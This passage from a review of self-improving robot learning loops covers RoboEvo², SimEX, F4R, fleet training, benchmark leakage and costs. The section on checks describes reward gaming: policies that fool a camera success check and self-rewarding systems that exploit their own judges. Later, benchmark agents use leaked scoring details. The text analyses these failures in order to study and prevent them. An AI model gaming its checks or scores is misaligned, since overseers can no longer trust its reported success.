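In one LIBERO-PRO task, a drawer stayed shut when the gripper pulled with its fingers pointing down. The agent's revised program put the fingers horizontally behind the handle, and the drawer opened. The system can save a repair like this as a new or revised skill, a note in memory, or a rule about when to use the policy. It keeps a revised skill only if the whole task then succeeds and tasks that previously succeeded using the skill still succeed. ASPIRE does not retest those earlier tasks.

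The repairs then train the policy. The network learns to imitate its own successes and the agent's successful corrections. It also learns from pairs of continuations that start in the same state, one successful and one failed. Let $y^+$ be the successful actions and $y^-$ the failed ones. The loss $L(y)$ measures how badly the network predicts the actions $y$ from the observation and the goal. Liu and colleagues compare it with $L_0(y)$, the loss of a frozen copy from the start of the round:

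$$\delta^+ = L(y^+) - L_0(y^+), \qquad \delta^- = L(y^-) - L_0(y^-).$$

The difference between the two changes is $\Delta = \delta^+ - \delta^-$.

A negative $\delta^+$ means that the network has become better at predicting the successful actions, and a positive $\delta^-$ means that it has become worse at predicting the failed ones. Training should therefore make $\Delta$ negative. The preference loss has two parts:

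$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\max\{\Delta, -m\} + m)^2\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(\delta^+, 0)^2 + \max(\delta^- - \kappa, 0)^2\right].$$

On LIBERO-PRO, the margin $m$ is 1 and the allowance $\kappa$ is 0.3. The gap term is 1 before training and reaches zero once $\Delta = -1$. This can happen even if the network becomes worse at both kinds of action. For example, $\delta^+ = 0.5$ and $\delta^- = 1.5$ also give $\Delta = -1$, but the proximity term adds a penalty of $0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69$. For both terms to be zero, $\delta^-$ can be at most 0.3, so $\delta^+$ must be $-0.7$ or lower, which means most of the change must come from getting better at the successful actions.

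The full training loss adds these terms to the ordinary imitation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_{\text{pref}}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} + \lambda_{\text{prox}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}}\right).$$

A further penalty protects weights that matter for older tasks. The system spreads half of its sampling evenly over the tasks and uses the other half to favour those with high failure rates. If there are only two tasks, one with 50% success comes up twice as often as one with 90%. After training, the system compares the new policy and harness with the old versions on development tasks and keeps each update only if it raises the success rate.

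### Eight rounds of RoboEvo²

The starting policy was $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on ordinary demonstrations. The table gives success rates for the policy alone and with the harness, which also lets an agent use the stored skills.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, policy alone | 11.0% | 32.1% | 52.3% | 76.4% | 84.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO, with harness | 30.4% | 46.1% | 68.3% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
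| RoboTwin, policy alone | 46.0% | 51.4% | 64.3% | 77.5% | – |
| RoboTwin, with harness | 48.8% | 58.6% | 77.1% | 87.4% | – |

In three complete runs on LIBERO-PRO, the policy alone reached final success rates between 82.1% and 84.9%, so the result is repeatable. The tests used new starting conditions, but the policy had practised these altered tasks. PEAR's model, which had not practised them, succeeded about 57% of the time on the same two kinds of change, new tasks and moved objects.

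Liu and colleagues argue that the policy gradually learns what the agent discovers. The LIBERO-PRO results support this, since the harness's advantage over the policy alone shrank from 19.4 to 6.4 percentage points. But on RoboTwin the advantage grew from 2.8 to 9.9 points, so the combined system was improving faster than the policy could learn its skills.

Revising both the policy and the harness worked better than revising only one. After three rounds, the combined system reached 46.1% when the policy stayed frozen, 49.0% when the harness stayed frozen, and 68.3% when both changed. The policy alone reached 33.6% with a frozen harness and 52.3% in the full system.

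In the first round, imitation alone raised the policy's success rate from 11.0% to 20.1%. Adding the gap term raised it to 29.9%, and then adding the proximity term raised it to 32.1%. All three versions trained on the same data, so more than half of the first round's gain came from contrasting corrections with their paired failures.

The results also depended on the repair method. A policy trained only on code repairs reached 21.0%, compared with 28.6% for repairs guided by demonstrations and 29.0% for repairs that could call the policy. A policy trained on all three reached 32.1%, though some of that gain may come from more repair attempts per failure.

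In RoboEvo², the policy still reached a 76.0% success rate after eight rounds when Qwen3.8-27B replaced GPT-6 Astra as the coding agent. In EmbodiedEvo, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the advice it had written for itself. One likely reason for the difference is that RoboEvo² trains the policy only on repairs that have worked, so a weaker agent's bad ideas waste time but don't reach the policy. After the eight rounds, ordinary reinforcement learning on task success raised the policy's success rate to 94.8% without any further repairs.

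### The test on a humanoid

Liu and colleagues moved the harness developed in RoboTwin to a Unitree G1-D, a humanoid with two arms and grippers. They adapted the robot interfaces and left the skills unchanged. The four tasks were stacking bowls, moving a block beside a container, putting a toy in a drawer, and taking a toy out and closing the drawer. The harness's programs succeeded in 47.5% of trials, enough to collect 10 successful examples of each task and train a first policy.

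When that policy failed, an operator put the robot and objects back roughly where they had been before the failure. The agent then searched for a correction without the operator steering the arms. This added 20 examples per task, for a total of 120. The final policies succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 32 of 40 for policies trained on 200 human demonstrations. The two-trial difference could easily be luck, but the similar results suggest that the agent's examples were about as useful as human ones on these tasks. With help from the harness, the robot succeeded in 38 of 40 trials.

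### Who chooses the practice, the reward and the data

| System | Who chooses the tasks | What scores an attempt | What trains the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | People | A person's judgement, spread over the attempt by a value function | All demonstrations, attempts and corrections so far |
| DeepMind's system | People | A frozen model's prediction of the steps left | The latest batch of attempts, then discarded |
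| PEAR | People, who add tasks as the model begins to succeed | The simulator's success signal | Recent groups that contain both successes and failures |
| RoboEvo² | People on the main benchmarks, with more practice on tasks that often fail | A success check for each task | Successes, working repairs and matched failures |

RECAP reuses old attempts because robot time is expensive, and its labels let it learn even from poor ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues discard old attempts to make training more stable, since data from an old policy can cause bad updates under the simple learning rule they used. Discarding attempts matters less for PEAR because a simulator can always produce more.

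The systems also differ in how easily an engineer could undo an update. RECAP restarts from the same pretrained network in every round, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift. On LIBERO-PRO, RoboEvo² trains added sets of weights called adapters, but on RoboTwin and the humanoid it trains the whole network. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the wider literature towards putting changes made after deployment into small, removable modules.

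In one experiment, RoboEvo² also chose what to practise. The agent looked at simulated scenes from a collection called MolmoSpaces, proposed goals for each, and trained the policy on its successful attempts. On 40 test tasks, the policy alone succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% for RATs, an agent that explores in a similar way but learns only programs. The policy succeeded in 99% of trials that involved closing something, but in only 9% of those that involved opening something, where RATs succeeded in 20%.

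## What has to be true for the loop to work?

Every loop described so far depends on the same five assumptions. There must be a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Attempts must be practical to repeat, and practice must resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. The system that proposes changes must already be able to suggest some good ones, and the changes it keeps must help in cases other than those that produced them. If one of these assumptions is false, a loop can still run for a long time, and its own scores may rise.

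### Success can be checked

Suppose a camera check on the drawer task accepts 5% of failed attempts (false positives) and rejects 5% of successful ones (false negatives). If the policy truly succeeds 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 100 successes, of which the check accepts 95, and 900 failures, of which it accepts 45. Only 95 of the 140 "successes" are real, or 68%. In general, if a fraction $p$ of attempts truly succeed, the real share of the accepted attempts is

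$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,p}{(1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate. At $p = 0.5$ the same check gives 95%. At $p = 0.02$, roughly where PEAR's model started on most LIBERO tasks, it gives 28%. PEAR escaped the problem because a simulator can read the exact state of the scene. A loop that relies on cameras gets its worst labels at the start, when the robot rarely succeeds and good examples matter most.

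Training on such labels teaches the robot to repeat some of its own failures. If the next policy reproduces the accepted attempts in the proportions in which it saw them, it still improves, from succeeding 10% of the time to 68%. If the check errs at random, 98% of the attempts it accepts in the next batch are real successes, so the following round of training includes far fewer failures.

But a check often repeats the same mistake. Suppose that in all 45 false successes, the gripper stopped in front of the drawer and hid the fact that it was shut. The new policy does this in 32% of its attempts, and the check accepts every one. The measured success rate is now about 97%, while the true rate is 68%. More rounds won't close the gap, because the check never rejects these false successes.

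Tether's published error rates imply that its vision-language model labelled about 16 of the robot arm's 861 failures as successes, or just under 2%. The model's success labels were correct 98.4% of the time, partly because the arm succeeded in more than half of its attempts. If the arm had succeeded only 10% of the time, about 84% of those labels would have been correct at the same error rates. The best detector on FailBench had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If its error rate were the same for successes and failures, only about 27% of its success labels would be correct for a policy with a 10% success rate.

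Errors also build up over a long run. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives the example of a check that accepts a certain bad change with probability 1/4. If the loop has three independent chances to accept it, the probability that it gets through at least once is $1 - (3/4)^3 = 37/64$, or 58%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also works out how many repeated checks would be enough to prevent this. If a single check wrongly accepts a bad candidate at most a third of the time, and the run compares at most $M$ candidates, a majority vote over

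$$N \ge 18\ln(M/\delta)$$

checks per candidate keeps the chance of any wrong acceptance below $\delta$. For 30 candidates and a 5% risk, that means 117 checks of each. The checks must also err independently, so asking the same model about the same photograph 117 times doesn't count.

### When the policy games the check

A policy can also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward gaming. Any reward function or success check is a proxy for what people want, and a learning algorithm raises the score by any route it finds. Random errors average out over many attempts, but gaming tends to get worse, because a longer search is more likely to find behaviour that scores well without meeting the goal. For example, a robot with one camera above the drawer might learn that holding its gripper at a certain angle looks like an open drawer, and then practise that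 instead of opening the drawer.

ENPIRE's agents can't edit their success check, which prevents the crudest kind of cheating, but a policy can still exploit flaws in the check as written. Hiding the final test from the system offers more protection. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* describes AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark for training algorithms that runs every proposed change afresh and scores it with a fixed evaluator hidden from the agent.

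*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the same pattern beyond robotics. It ranked the feedback that systems learn from, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. Demonstrated self-improvement was strongest where the feedback was most reliable, and systems that reward themselves learned to exploit their own judges. Most robot tasks fall between the two ends of this ranking. Sensors can measure how far a drawer has opened but can't certify that a towel is neatly folded.

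### Trials are cheap enough to repeat

The number of attempts a loop needs depends mostly on how large its improvements are. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), about 30 attempts with each version are enough to detect a rise in success from 60% to 90%. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 each. At 20 attempts an hour on a real arm, the first comparison takes about three hours and the second about 35. Later gains therefore take longer to confirm, because the early ones are larger.

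In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a loop for 30 rounds, testing each change on 100 simulated attempts. An attempt could last up to half an hour because the robot waited for a language model at every step. The simulator ran all 100 at once, so a round of tests took about as long as a single attempt. One real robot, making the attempts one after another, might have needed two months for all 30 rounds.

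A loop can reduce the number of physical trials by doing most of its work in simulation between them. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín et al., 2026) compared this approach with physical trials alone on three real tasks for a two-armed robot: moving plates into a tote, folding a towel, and showing objects to a barcode reader before putting them away. Each method had five trials per task to improve, about 10 minutes of robot time, with a person resetting the scene. SimEX then succeeded in 26 of 30 tests, while the researchers' own version of ENPIRE, which learned only from the physical trials, succeeded in 3.

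ENPIRE is designed for long runs with automatic resets, so this result is a poor measure of what it can do. The result does show how little an agent can learn from five physical trials alone.

### Practice resembles use

Moving practice into a simulator makes the loop depend on the simulator's physics. Friction, contact and the behaviour of cloth are hard to reproduce, and a search can easily settle on a method that works only in the simulator, as plain Eureka did with the Go1. SimEX and F4R use real attempts to decide what to simulate, which DrEureka does not.

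In SimEX, a coding agent first builds a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace. It then spends a long first stage in that simulation, inventing tasks, writing a success check for each, finding something the robot does badly and improving it. The agent keeps a toolbox of two files, one with functions for seeing and moving and one with written advice on using them. For each new task, a language model uses the toolbox to write a new program, then discards that program afterwards.

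The second stage starts with one attempt on the real robot. SimEX replays the same program in the simulator, and the agent compares the two recordings. If the plate slipped out of the real gripper but stayed put in the simulated one, the agent edits the simulator and replays the program until the simulated plate slips too. The agent then writes several repairs, each based on a different explanation of the failure, and tries them all in the corrected simulator. Using its own judgment rather than a formula, it reviews the videos and scores, decides how far to trust each test, and either chooses one repair for the next real attempt or keeps the toolbox as it was.

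To measure what each stage contributed, Hu and colleagues replaced the robot with a second simulator that had different physics, since so many runs on hardware would have taken too long. On the barcode tasks, the toolbox from the first stage scored close to zero before any adaptation, so the difference between the simulators was large enough to matter. After five trials, the full method reached 85%. An agent that repaired the toolbox directly after each trial, without testing the repairs in simulation, reached 58%, and a version without the open-ended first stage reached only 24%. The first stage was useful even though its toolbox didn't work at first, because the agent could fix it with a few repairs.

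One real trial is rarely enough to identify what is wrong with a simulator. If a drawer sticks in the trial, the agent can reproduce the failure in simulation by adding friction to the runner or by weakening the grip, and these two corrections call for different repairs. SimEX leaves the choice between them to the agent's judgement.

*RoboBuilder* (2026), which describes agents that design and redesign small robots, sets stricter conditions. Before simulating anything, the agent must record the real failure, including at least three differences between the real and simulated attempts. It must also classify each failure as a flaw in the design, a gap in the simulator or a mistake by the person who built or operated the robot. The loop accepts a corrected simulator only if the old design fails in simulation the same way it failed in reality, and it uses the correction only for the redesign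 that follows. Even so, a simulator can reproduce an old failure for the wrong reason. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) suggests a sensible division of labour, in which simulation can be used to propose a path around an obstacle, but the reliability of the grasp has to be tested on the real robot.

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns real failures into simulated practice scenes for a neural policy. A vision-language model analyzes the video of a failed attempt, finds the earliest point at which something went wrong, and identifies the likely cause, such as a drawer at an unfamiliar angle. The system then rebuilds the scene in simulation, using one phone video of the workspace filmed by a person and photos of the objects from the robot's wrist camera. It creates many versions of the scene that vary the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. It adapts earlier successful movements to these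 scenes, trains the policy on the results together with the original real demonstrations, and finishes with reinforcement learning in the same scenes.

Yu and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm. Under the conditions that had caused failures, success rose from 26% to 90%. An hour of new human demonstrations aimed at the same failures raised it to 71%, and a method that varied the simulation broadly, without diagnosing the failures, raised it to 77.5%. In the drawer task, the original policy had learned to push in one direction and never closed a drawer that stood at a different angle. After F4R, it succeeded 85% of the time.

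The 90% measures how well F4R repairs known weaknesses, because the tests used the kinds of failure the policy had just practised. The policy may still have other weaknesses, so the system repeats the loop. In a three-round test, success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%.

F4R's simulations were a useful but inexact guide to real performance. Yu and colleagues ran 24 versions of the policy in simulation and in reality, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the success rates. That is enough to tell good versions from bad ones, but not to separate two that are close. The diagnosis can also fail. GPT-5.5 named the correct stage and cause on its first try in 69 of 80 attempts that people had already labelled. Most of the cases it never got right involved a slight shift of the camera.

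### The proposer already knows enough

Even with a perfect check and unlimited trials, a system can't improve if none of its attempts succeed. In F4R, when Yu and colleagues removed the adapted demonstrations and left only reinforcement learning, success under the failure conditions rose to just 32.5%, because the policy almost never produced a success it could learn from. With the demonstrations and no reinforcement learning, success reached 84%. The demonstrations gave the policy roughly the right behavior, and reinforcement learning refined it.

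For a coding agent, that starting knowledge comes from the language model. Hu and colleagues ran SimEX on the barcode tasks with four models and changed nothing else. GPT-5.5 reached 67%, Opus 5 77%, GPT-6 Astra 82% and Fable 5.1 85%. As with ASPIRE, the result depended partly on the model running the loop. The method also mattered, since SimEX beat the best rival method by more than 50 percentage points with every model.

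Even strong models produce many bad ideas. In the 100-attempt run in *Scale and Selection*, 22 of the agent's 30 proposed changes scored no better than the version they were meant to replace. These failures do no lasting harm as long as the loop can distinguish them from the other eight.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that recognising useful changes may be harder than generating them. The researchers had a model write 100 pieces of advice for a software agent and tested each one 16 times on each of 10 unfamiliar tasks, for 16,000 runs in all. Many of the pieces helped, and keeping the best of a larger set produced gains. But the researchers could not reliably identify the useful pieces from test runs or a language model's opinion. Software agents are much easier to test than robots, so a robot loop with a few dozen attempts per change is unlikely to do better.

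### Kept changes help beyond the cases that produced them

Wei and colleagues studied this problem by keeping the proposer fixed and varying only the rule for accepting its changes. One agent controls a simulated arm through a three-dimensional display, moving a virtual gripper to where the arm's gripper should go. A second agent, the proposer, reads the full record of the first agent's attempts and makes one change to that agent's harness. The proposer must look for a general cause of failure and may not change the scoring. Both agents use GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's weights do not change.

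Under the first rule, every change became the basis for the next one. Under the second, which Wei and colleagues call Champion-Challenger, a new version replaced the old one only if it succeeded in more of the same practice cases. They repeated the comparison with different numbers of practice cases. After the runs with the second rule, they also tested the final version on 100 attempts at ten tasks not used in practice. The original harness scored 51% on those tasks.

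| Practice cases per round | Practice success, every change kept | Practice success, only better versions kept | Changes kept, of 30 | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% → 0% | 20% → 40% | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 10% | 30% → 70% | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 15% | 40% → 55% | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 42% → 38% | 41% → 60% | 8 | 67% |

When the loop kept every change, performance rose for a few rounds and then fell, because bad changes stayed in and later changes built on them. Wei and colleagues stopped those runs after 10 or 20 rounds and never tested the results on new tasks. The drop from 42% to 38% could easily be chance, and the drop from 40% to zero is a difference of two attempts out of five. Still, all four runs ended lower than they began, which is fairly good evidence that an agent shouldn't approve its own work automatically.

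The first row also shows how noisy these scores are. Both runs began with the same harness and the same five cases, but the harness scored 40% in one evaluation and 20% in the other.

A strict acceptance rule wasn't enough when the practice set was small. With 10 cases, the loop reached 70% on the practice set, the highest of any run, but only 54% on new tasks. It overfit to the practice set, because a change that happens to suit two or three of the ten layouts raises the score by 20 or 30 points even if it doesn't help on other tasks. With five cases, the practice score doubled, but the final version did slightly worse on new tasks than the one it started from. Only the run with 100 cases produced a clear gain. That run also used 20 times as many attempts as the smallest one, and Wei and colleagues ran each setting once, so the study doesn't show whether a few large rounds work better than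 many small ones for the same total number of attempts.

Luck causes trouble even when the practice cases are perfectly representative. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) sets out the mathematics for loops that improve language models. Suppose a loop compares $K$ new versions with the current one on $n$ cases, and none of them is actually any better. Let $v$ be the variance, per case, of the difference between two versions' results. If the errors are independent, the best of the $K$ will appear to be better by about

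$$\kappa_K \sqrt{v/n}, \qquad \kappa_4 \approx 1.03, \quad \kappa_{16} \approx 1.77.$$

With $v = 0.2$, the upper end of the range measured in that paper, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good versions tested on 20 cases will look 18 percentage points better than the current one. On 100 cases it will still look 8 points better.

The lucky version then becomes the standard that later ones must beat. In Wei and colleagues' printed algorithm, the champion keeps its winning score and doesn't run again, so a fluke can block real improvements for many rounds. Retesting the winner on fresh cases, as RHO does with its validation set, removes most of this error. *RRSI* (2026) describes a rule for software agents under which a gain smaller than the expected noise doesn't count as proof of improvement, and a change that makes the agent more expensive to run must produce a larger gain.

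Some of the changes kept in *Scale and Selection* also helped a model that had taken no part in developing them. In a shorter run on ten simulated kitchen tasks, two accepted changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 2 successes in 100 to 37. The researchers then gave the revised harness to GPT-6 Astra, which went from 37 successes to 83 on the same 100 cases. This shows that the changes suited more than one model, but because the cases weren't new, it doesn't show that the changes would help in other scenes.

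Wei and colleagues also let the agent call a VLA and retrained the VLA on the successful attempts. On the RoboCasa365 benchmark, the retrained VLA's score when working alone rose from 57.4% to 62.2%. Nearly all the gain came on multi-step tasks outside its original training, where its score rose from 32.1% to 45.3%. It is unclear from the paper whether the agent had practised those same tasks while collecting the data. If it had, the gain came from practice rather than generalisation.

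### What a leaderboard score can hide

A public benchmark is a development set that everyone shares. On 19 October 2026, Leiphone's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reported that Manifold AI's agent ranked first among agents on RoboDojo with 46.58 points, compared with 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 December, agents led the RoboDojo leaderboard with scores of up to 87.52%. The organisers found that some entries contained task-specific guides and scoring details.

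A task-specific guide can be legitimate. EmbodiedEvo's agent wrote its own guides, saved as Skills and Lessons, after practising each task. But a score doesn't show whether the guide came from the robot's own practice or from a person who had studied the 42 tasks. Using scoring details is harder to defend. An agent that knows exactly how far a drawer must open to count as open can stop there, which is useful only on the benchmark. So the rise from 46.58 to 87.52 in six weeks reflects better agents and, to an unknown extent, better preparation for one test.

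RoboDojo isn't the only robot benchmark with this problem. In June, Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers of RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots, had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the results. An agent leads RoboLab, a simulated benchmark run by NVIDIA, with 2,579 successes in 3,000 attempts (86.0%). NVIDIA argues that RoboLab is relevant because it ranks policies in much the same order as RoboArena. NVIDIA is now revising how teams submit entries.

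One remedy, used in *RRSI*, is to have a critic check each new version for leaked test information before the full evaluation. Another is to control where an agent's notes come from. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and practises each of ten tasks five times. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote during those attempts. The test uses ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. Under these rules the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

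## Do these loops speed up robot development?

A loop can speed up development by shortening the elapsed time until a robot has a working policy, reducing the hours people spend on the work, or reducing the overall use of robots, tokens and computing. Improving one of these measures can worsen another. HALTER, which plans its own resets, saved most of the human time but made each attempt more than twice as long. A laboratory short of staff would gladly accept longer attempts to save staff time, but one with a single robot and a deadline might not.

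### What eight robots gained

ENPIRE, which gives each robot station its own coding agent, provides the clearest measurements of elapsed time. Xiao and colleagues compared teams of one, four and eight stations on two tasks. In the table, robot-hours are elapsed time multiplied by the number of robots.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Speed-up | Robot-hours, one robot | Robot-hours, eight robots |
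|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 2.5 | 5 | 16 |
| Pin insertion | over 90 minutes | about 40 minutes | at least 2.25 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The larger team finished sooner but used more than three times as many robot-hours. It also used each robot for a smaller share of the time. An arm stands idle while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model, and agents in a team also have to read and summarise one another's work. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to team size up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. The number of tokens needed for one successful policy grew much faster than the elapsed time fell.

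A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea of how far this could go. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the work can't be shared and $N$ robots divide the rest evenly. The speed-up is then

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

Setting $S(8) = 2.5$ gives $s \approx 0.31$. Even with unlimited robots, the speed-up could not exceed $1/0.31$, or about 3.2, so Push-T would still take more than an hour and a half. Going from eight to 16 robots would save only about 13 minutes.

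The formula assumes a fixed amount of work and no time spent on coordination. But a search can end early if any one agent has a good idea, which could raise the limit. And the time agents spend reading each other's results grows with the team, which could make a very large team slower than a medium-sized one. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, points out that teams also sometimes reached a higher final score than a single agent, probably because they explored more possible solutions.

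Fleets can scale much better when the robots only collect data. *SOP* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reports that the time to reach a given level of performance fell almost in proportion to the number of robots. The robots send their attempts to one central computer, which trains a shared policy and returns the new weights in seconds to tens of seconds. People chose the learning method in advance, and they take over when a robot is about to fail. Each extra robot therefore adds data but not another researcher whose work the others must read, which probably explains most of the difference from ENPIRE.

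The largest test of this kind, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 of AgiBot's two-armed G2 robots. The system takes about the last three seconds before a failure, finds the most similar moments in successful attempts, and trains more often on the actions the robots took in those moments. In packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The study therefore shows that more robots can produce a better policy, but not how much sooner a larger fleet would match the performance of a smaller one.

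### The hours people still spend

Xiao and colleagues also say that ENPIRE reached 100% success at pin insertion faster than a leading human-in-the-loop method. Several of the same researchers introduced that method in 2025, and ENPIRE's training code incorporates it. Because the agents began with a working method that people had invented, the comparison shows how quickly they can adapt it to a task. Developing one from scratch might take them much longer.

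The times for ENPIRE also exclude the stage in which people and agents set up the stations and the success check. Xiao and colleagues describe the human work in this stage as a one-time effort spread over all later experiments, which is reasonable if there are many. Suppose set-up takes people 20 hours, and running a search by hand would take 5 hours of their time. The loop would then need to replace four searches on the same task to make up for the set-up time. For a single search, it would take 15 more hours of human time than working by hand. A fleet also needs some attention after set-up, and the paper's acknowledgements list five people who operated it.

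In the 96-robot study, people labelled every attempt and reset every scene. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so 96 robots working without a break could finish nearly 40 attempts a minute, each needing a label and a newly emptied box. The method saves expert labour because nobody has to steer the robots to correct them, but it started with policies that experts had already corrected. Averaged over the study's five tasks, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time. Human corrections raised this to 81.0%, and the robots' own experience then raised it to 97.3%.

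Operators also had to spend time repairing hardware faults. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. The software restarted only the affected robot's program, so faults took up just 1.3% of total robot time. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet, the share of time lost would have roughly doubled with each doubling of the fleet.

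### Fewer demonstrations

RoboEvo², which trains a policy on a coding agent's repairs, offers the best evidence that these loops reduce the amount of data needed. On RoboTwin's randomised scenes, Liu and colleagues started with 2,500 demonstrations and let the system add 5,000 of its own successful attempts. The resulting policy succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a policy trained on 7,500 ordinary demonstrations and 76.8% for one trained on 27,500. Collecting data in response to the policy's failures therefore achieved about the same success rate as ordinary collection with just over a quarter of the data.

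That doesn't translate directly into human hours, because RoboTwin generates its demonstrations automatically. The 20,000 that RoboEvo² did without would mostly have taken computing time. RoboEvo²'s coding agent also cost $719 in the first round, falling to $324 by the fifth as the policy left fewer failures to repair. If the cost fell in every round, the total was between about $2,000 and $3,200, or 40 to 64 cents for each attempt that the system kept.

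The test on Unitree's humanoid gives a better idea of how much human work the agent saves, because its 120 demonstrations replaced 200 that a person would have had to steer. However, an operator had to reset the scene for 80 of the 120. Resetting it requires less skill than steering two robot arms but may not take much less time, and the comparison counts demonstrations instead of hours.

### Waiting and paying for the model

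A robot that consults a large model while it works pays for every decision in time and money. Dong and colleagues estimate the delay as

$$T \approx N\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{net}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of calls to the model, and the three times are those of the model, the tools it uses and the network. In one humanoid study they describe, a single trial with GPT-6 Astra lasted over an hour, and the robot spent about 90% of that time waiting for the model.

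Many simulators hide the delay by pausing while the model computes. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving objects when the simulator paused, but 17 when it kept running. In another test, agents finished about as many tasks either way, but collisions increased twelvefold when the simulator kept running. A loop that develops a robot's behaviour in a simulator that pauses may therefore keep changes that work only when the robot's surroundings stop moving while the model computes.

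In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) measured how much a smaller model can save. They trained Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, on its own successful attempts at 40 simple simulated tasks, with no data from real robots. They then compared the trained model, called ZAP, with GPT-6 Astra on ten real tasks, using the same harness for both. Each model succeeded in 29 of 30 trials.

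| Average per real task | ZAP | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 146 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Turns | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| Time per turn | 6.2 seconds | 19.0 seconds |
| Cost | $0.29 | $4.87 |

The two models took a similar number of turns, so the time saved came from faster turns. GPT-6 Astra ran at its highest reasoning level. A lower level might have cost less, but it might not have been much faster. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed all five trials of an assembly task at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with average times between 9.2 and 9.9 minutes.

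ZAP's $0.29 covers renting a graphics processor for 146 seconds but not the cost of training. Pikus and colleagues' work resembles PEAR, which trained another 27-billion-parameter model to control robots. According to Dong and colleagues, PEAR used about 50,000 processor-hours, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Saving $4.58 per task would recover that cost after about 22,000 tasks, or 37 days of non-stop work by one robot at ZAP's pace. The large model is cheaper for a task that a company will run a few hundred times.

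Neither price includes paying a person to watch the robot. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, supervision would add $1.22 per task with ZAP and $3.31 with GPT-6 Astra. Supervision would be ZAP's largest expense by far, so a robot reliable enough to work unattended would save more money than a cheaper model would.

A low price per attempt can also mislead if the model often fails. On the assembly task in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all five trials at $3.94 each. GPT-5.6 Terra's one success in five trials cost $1.98, but if its failures cost as much, it spent almost $10 per success. Dong and colleagues describe a larger comparison in which the model with the lowest token prices cost $93.30 per success, against $11.20 for the best model.

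Better harnesses can cut these costs without any training. Much of the cost comes from resending the same images and history to the model at each call. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens for agents that use GPT-6 Astra. Dong and colleagues cite another system in which a language model reviewed every fourth action of a vision-language-action model instead of every one. This cut token use from 7.66 million to 2.80 million and raised the success rate.

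The most thorough solution is to remove the large model from routine work. A coding agent can write a program that runs without the model, as PyRUA-REAL's agents did for building and dismantling a block tower. RoboEvo² instead trains a neural network on the agent's successful corrections. Both methods use the large model up front instead of on every run, but only for situations that the program or network can handle. When the task changes, the robot may need the large model again.

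### Is research the bottleneck?

All these savings come from the search for a better policy. If that search takes a third of a project's development time, making it ten times faster shortens the project by 30%. Many roboticists think the remaining difficulties are in other parts of the work, above all in data.

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported dataset from people steering robots contained about one year of recordings and took under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

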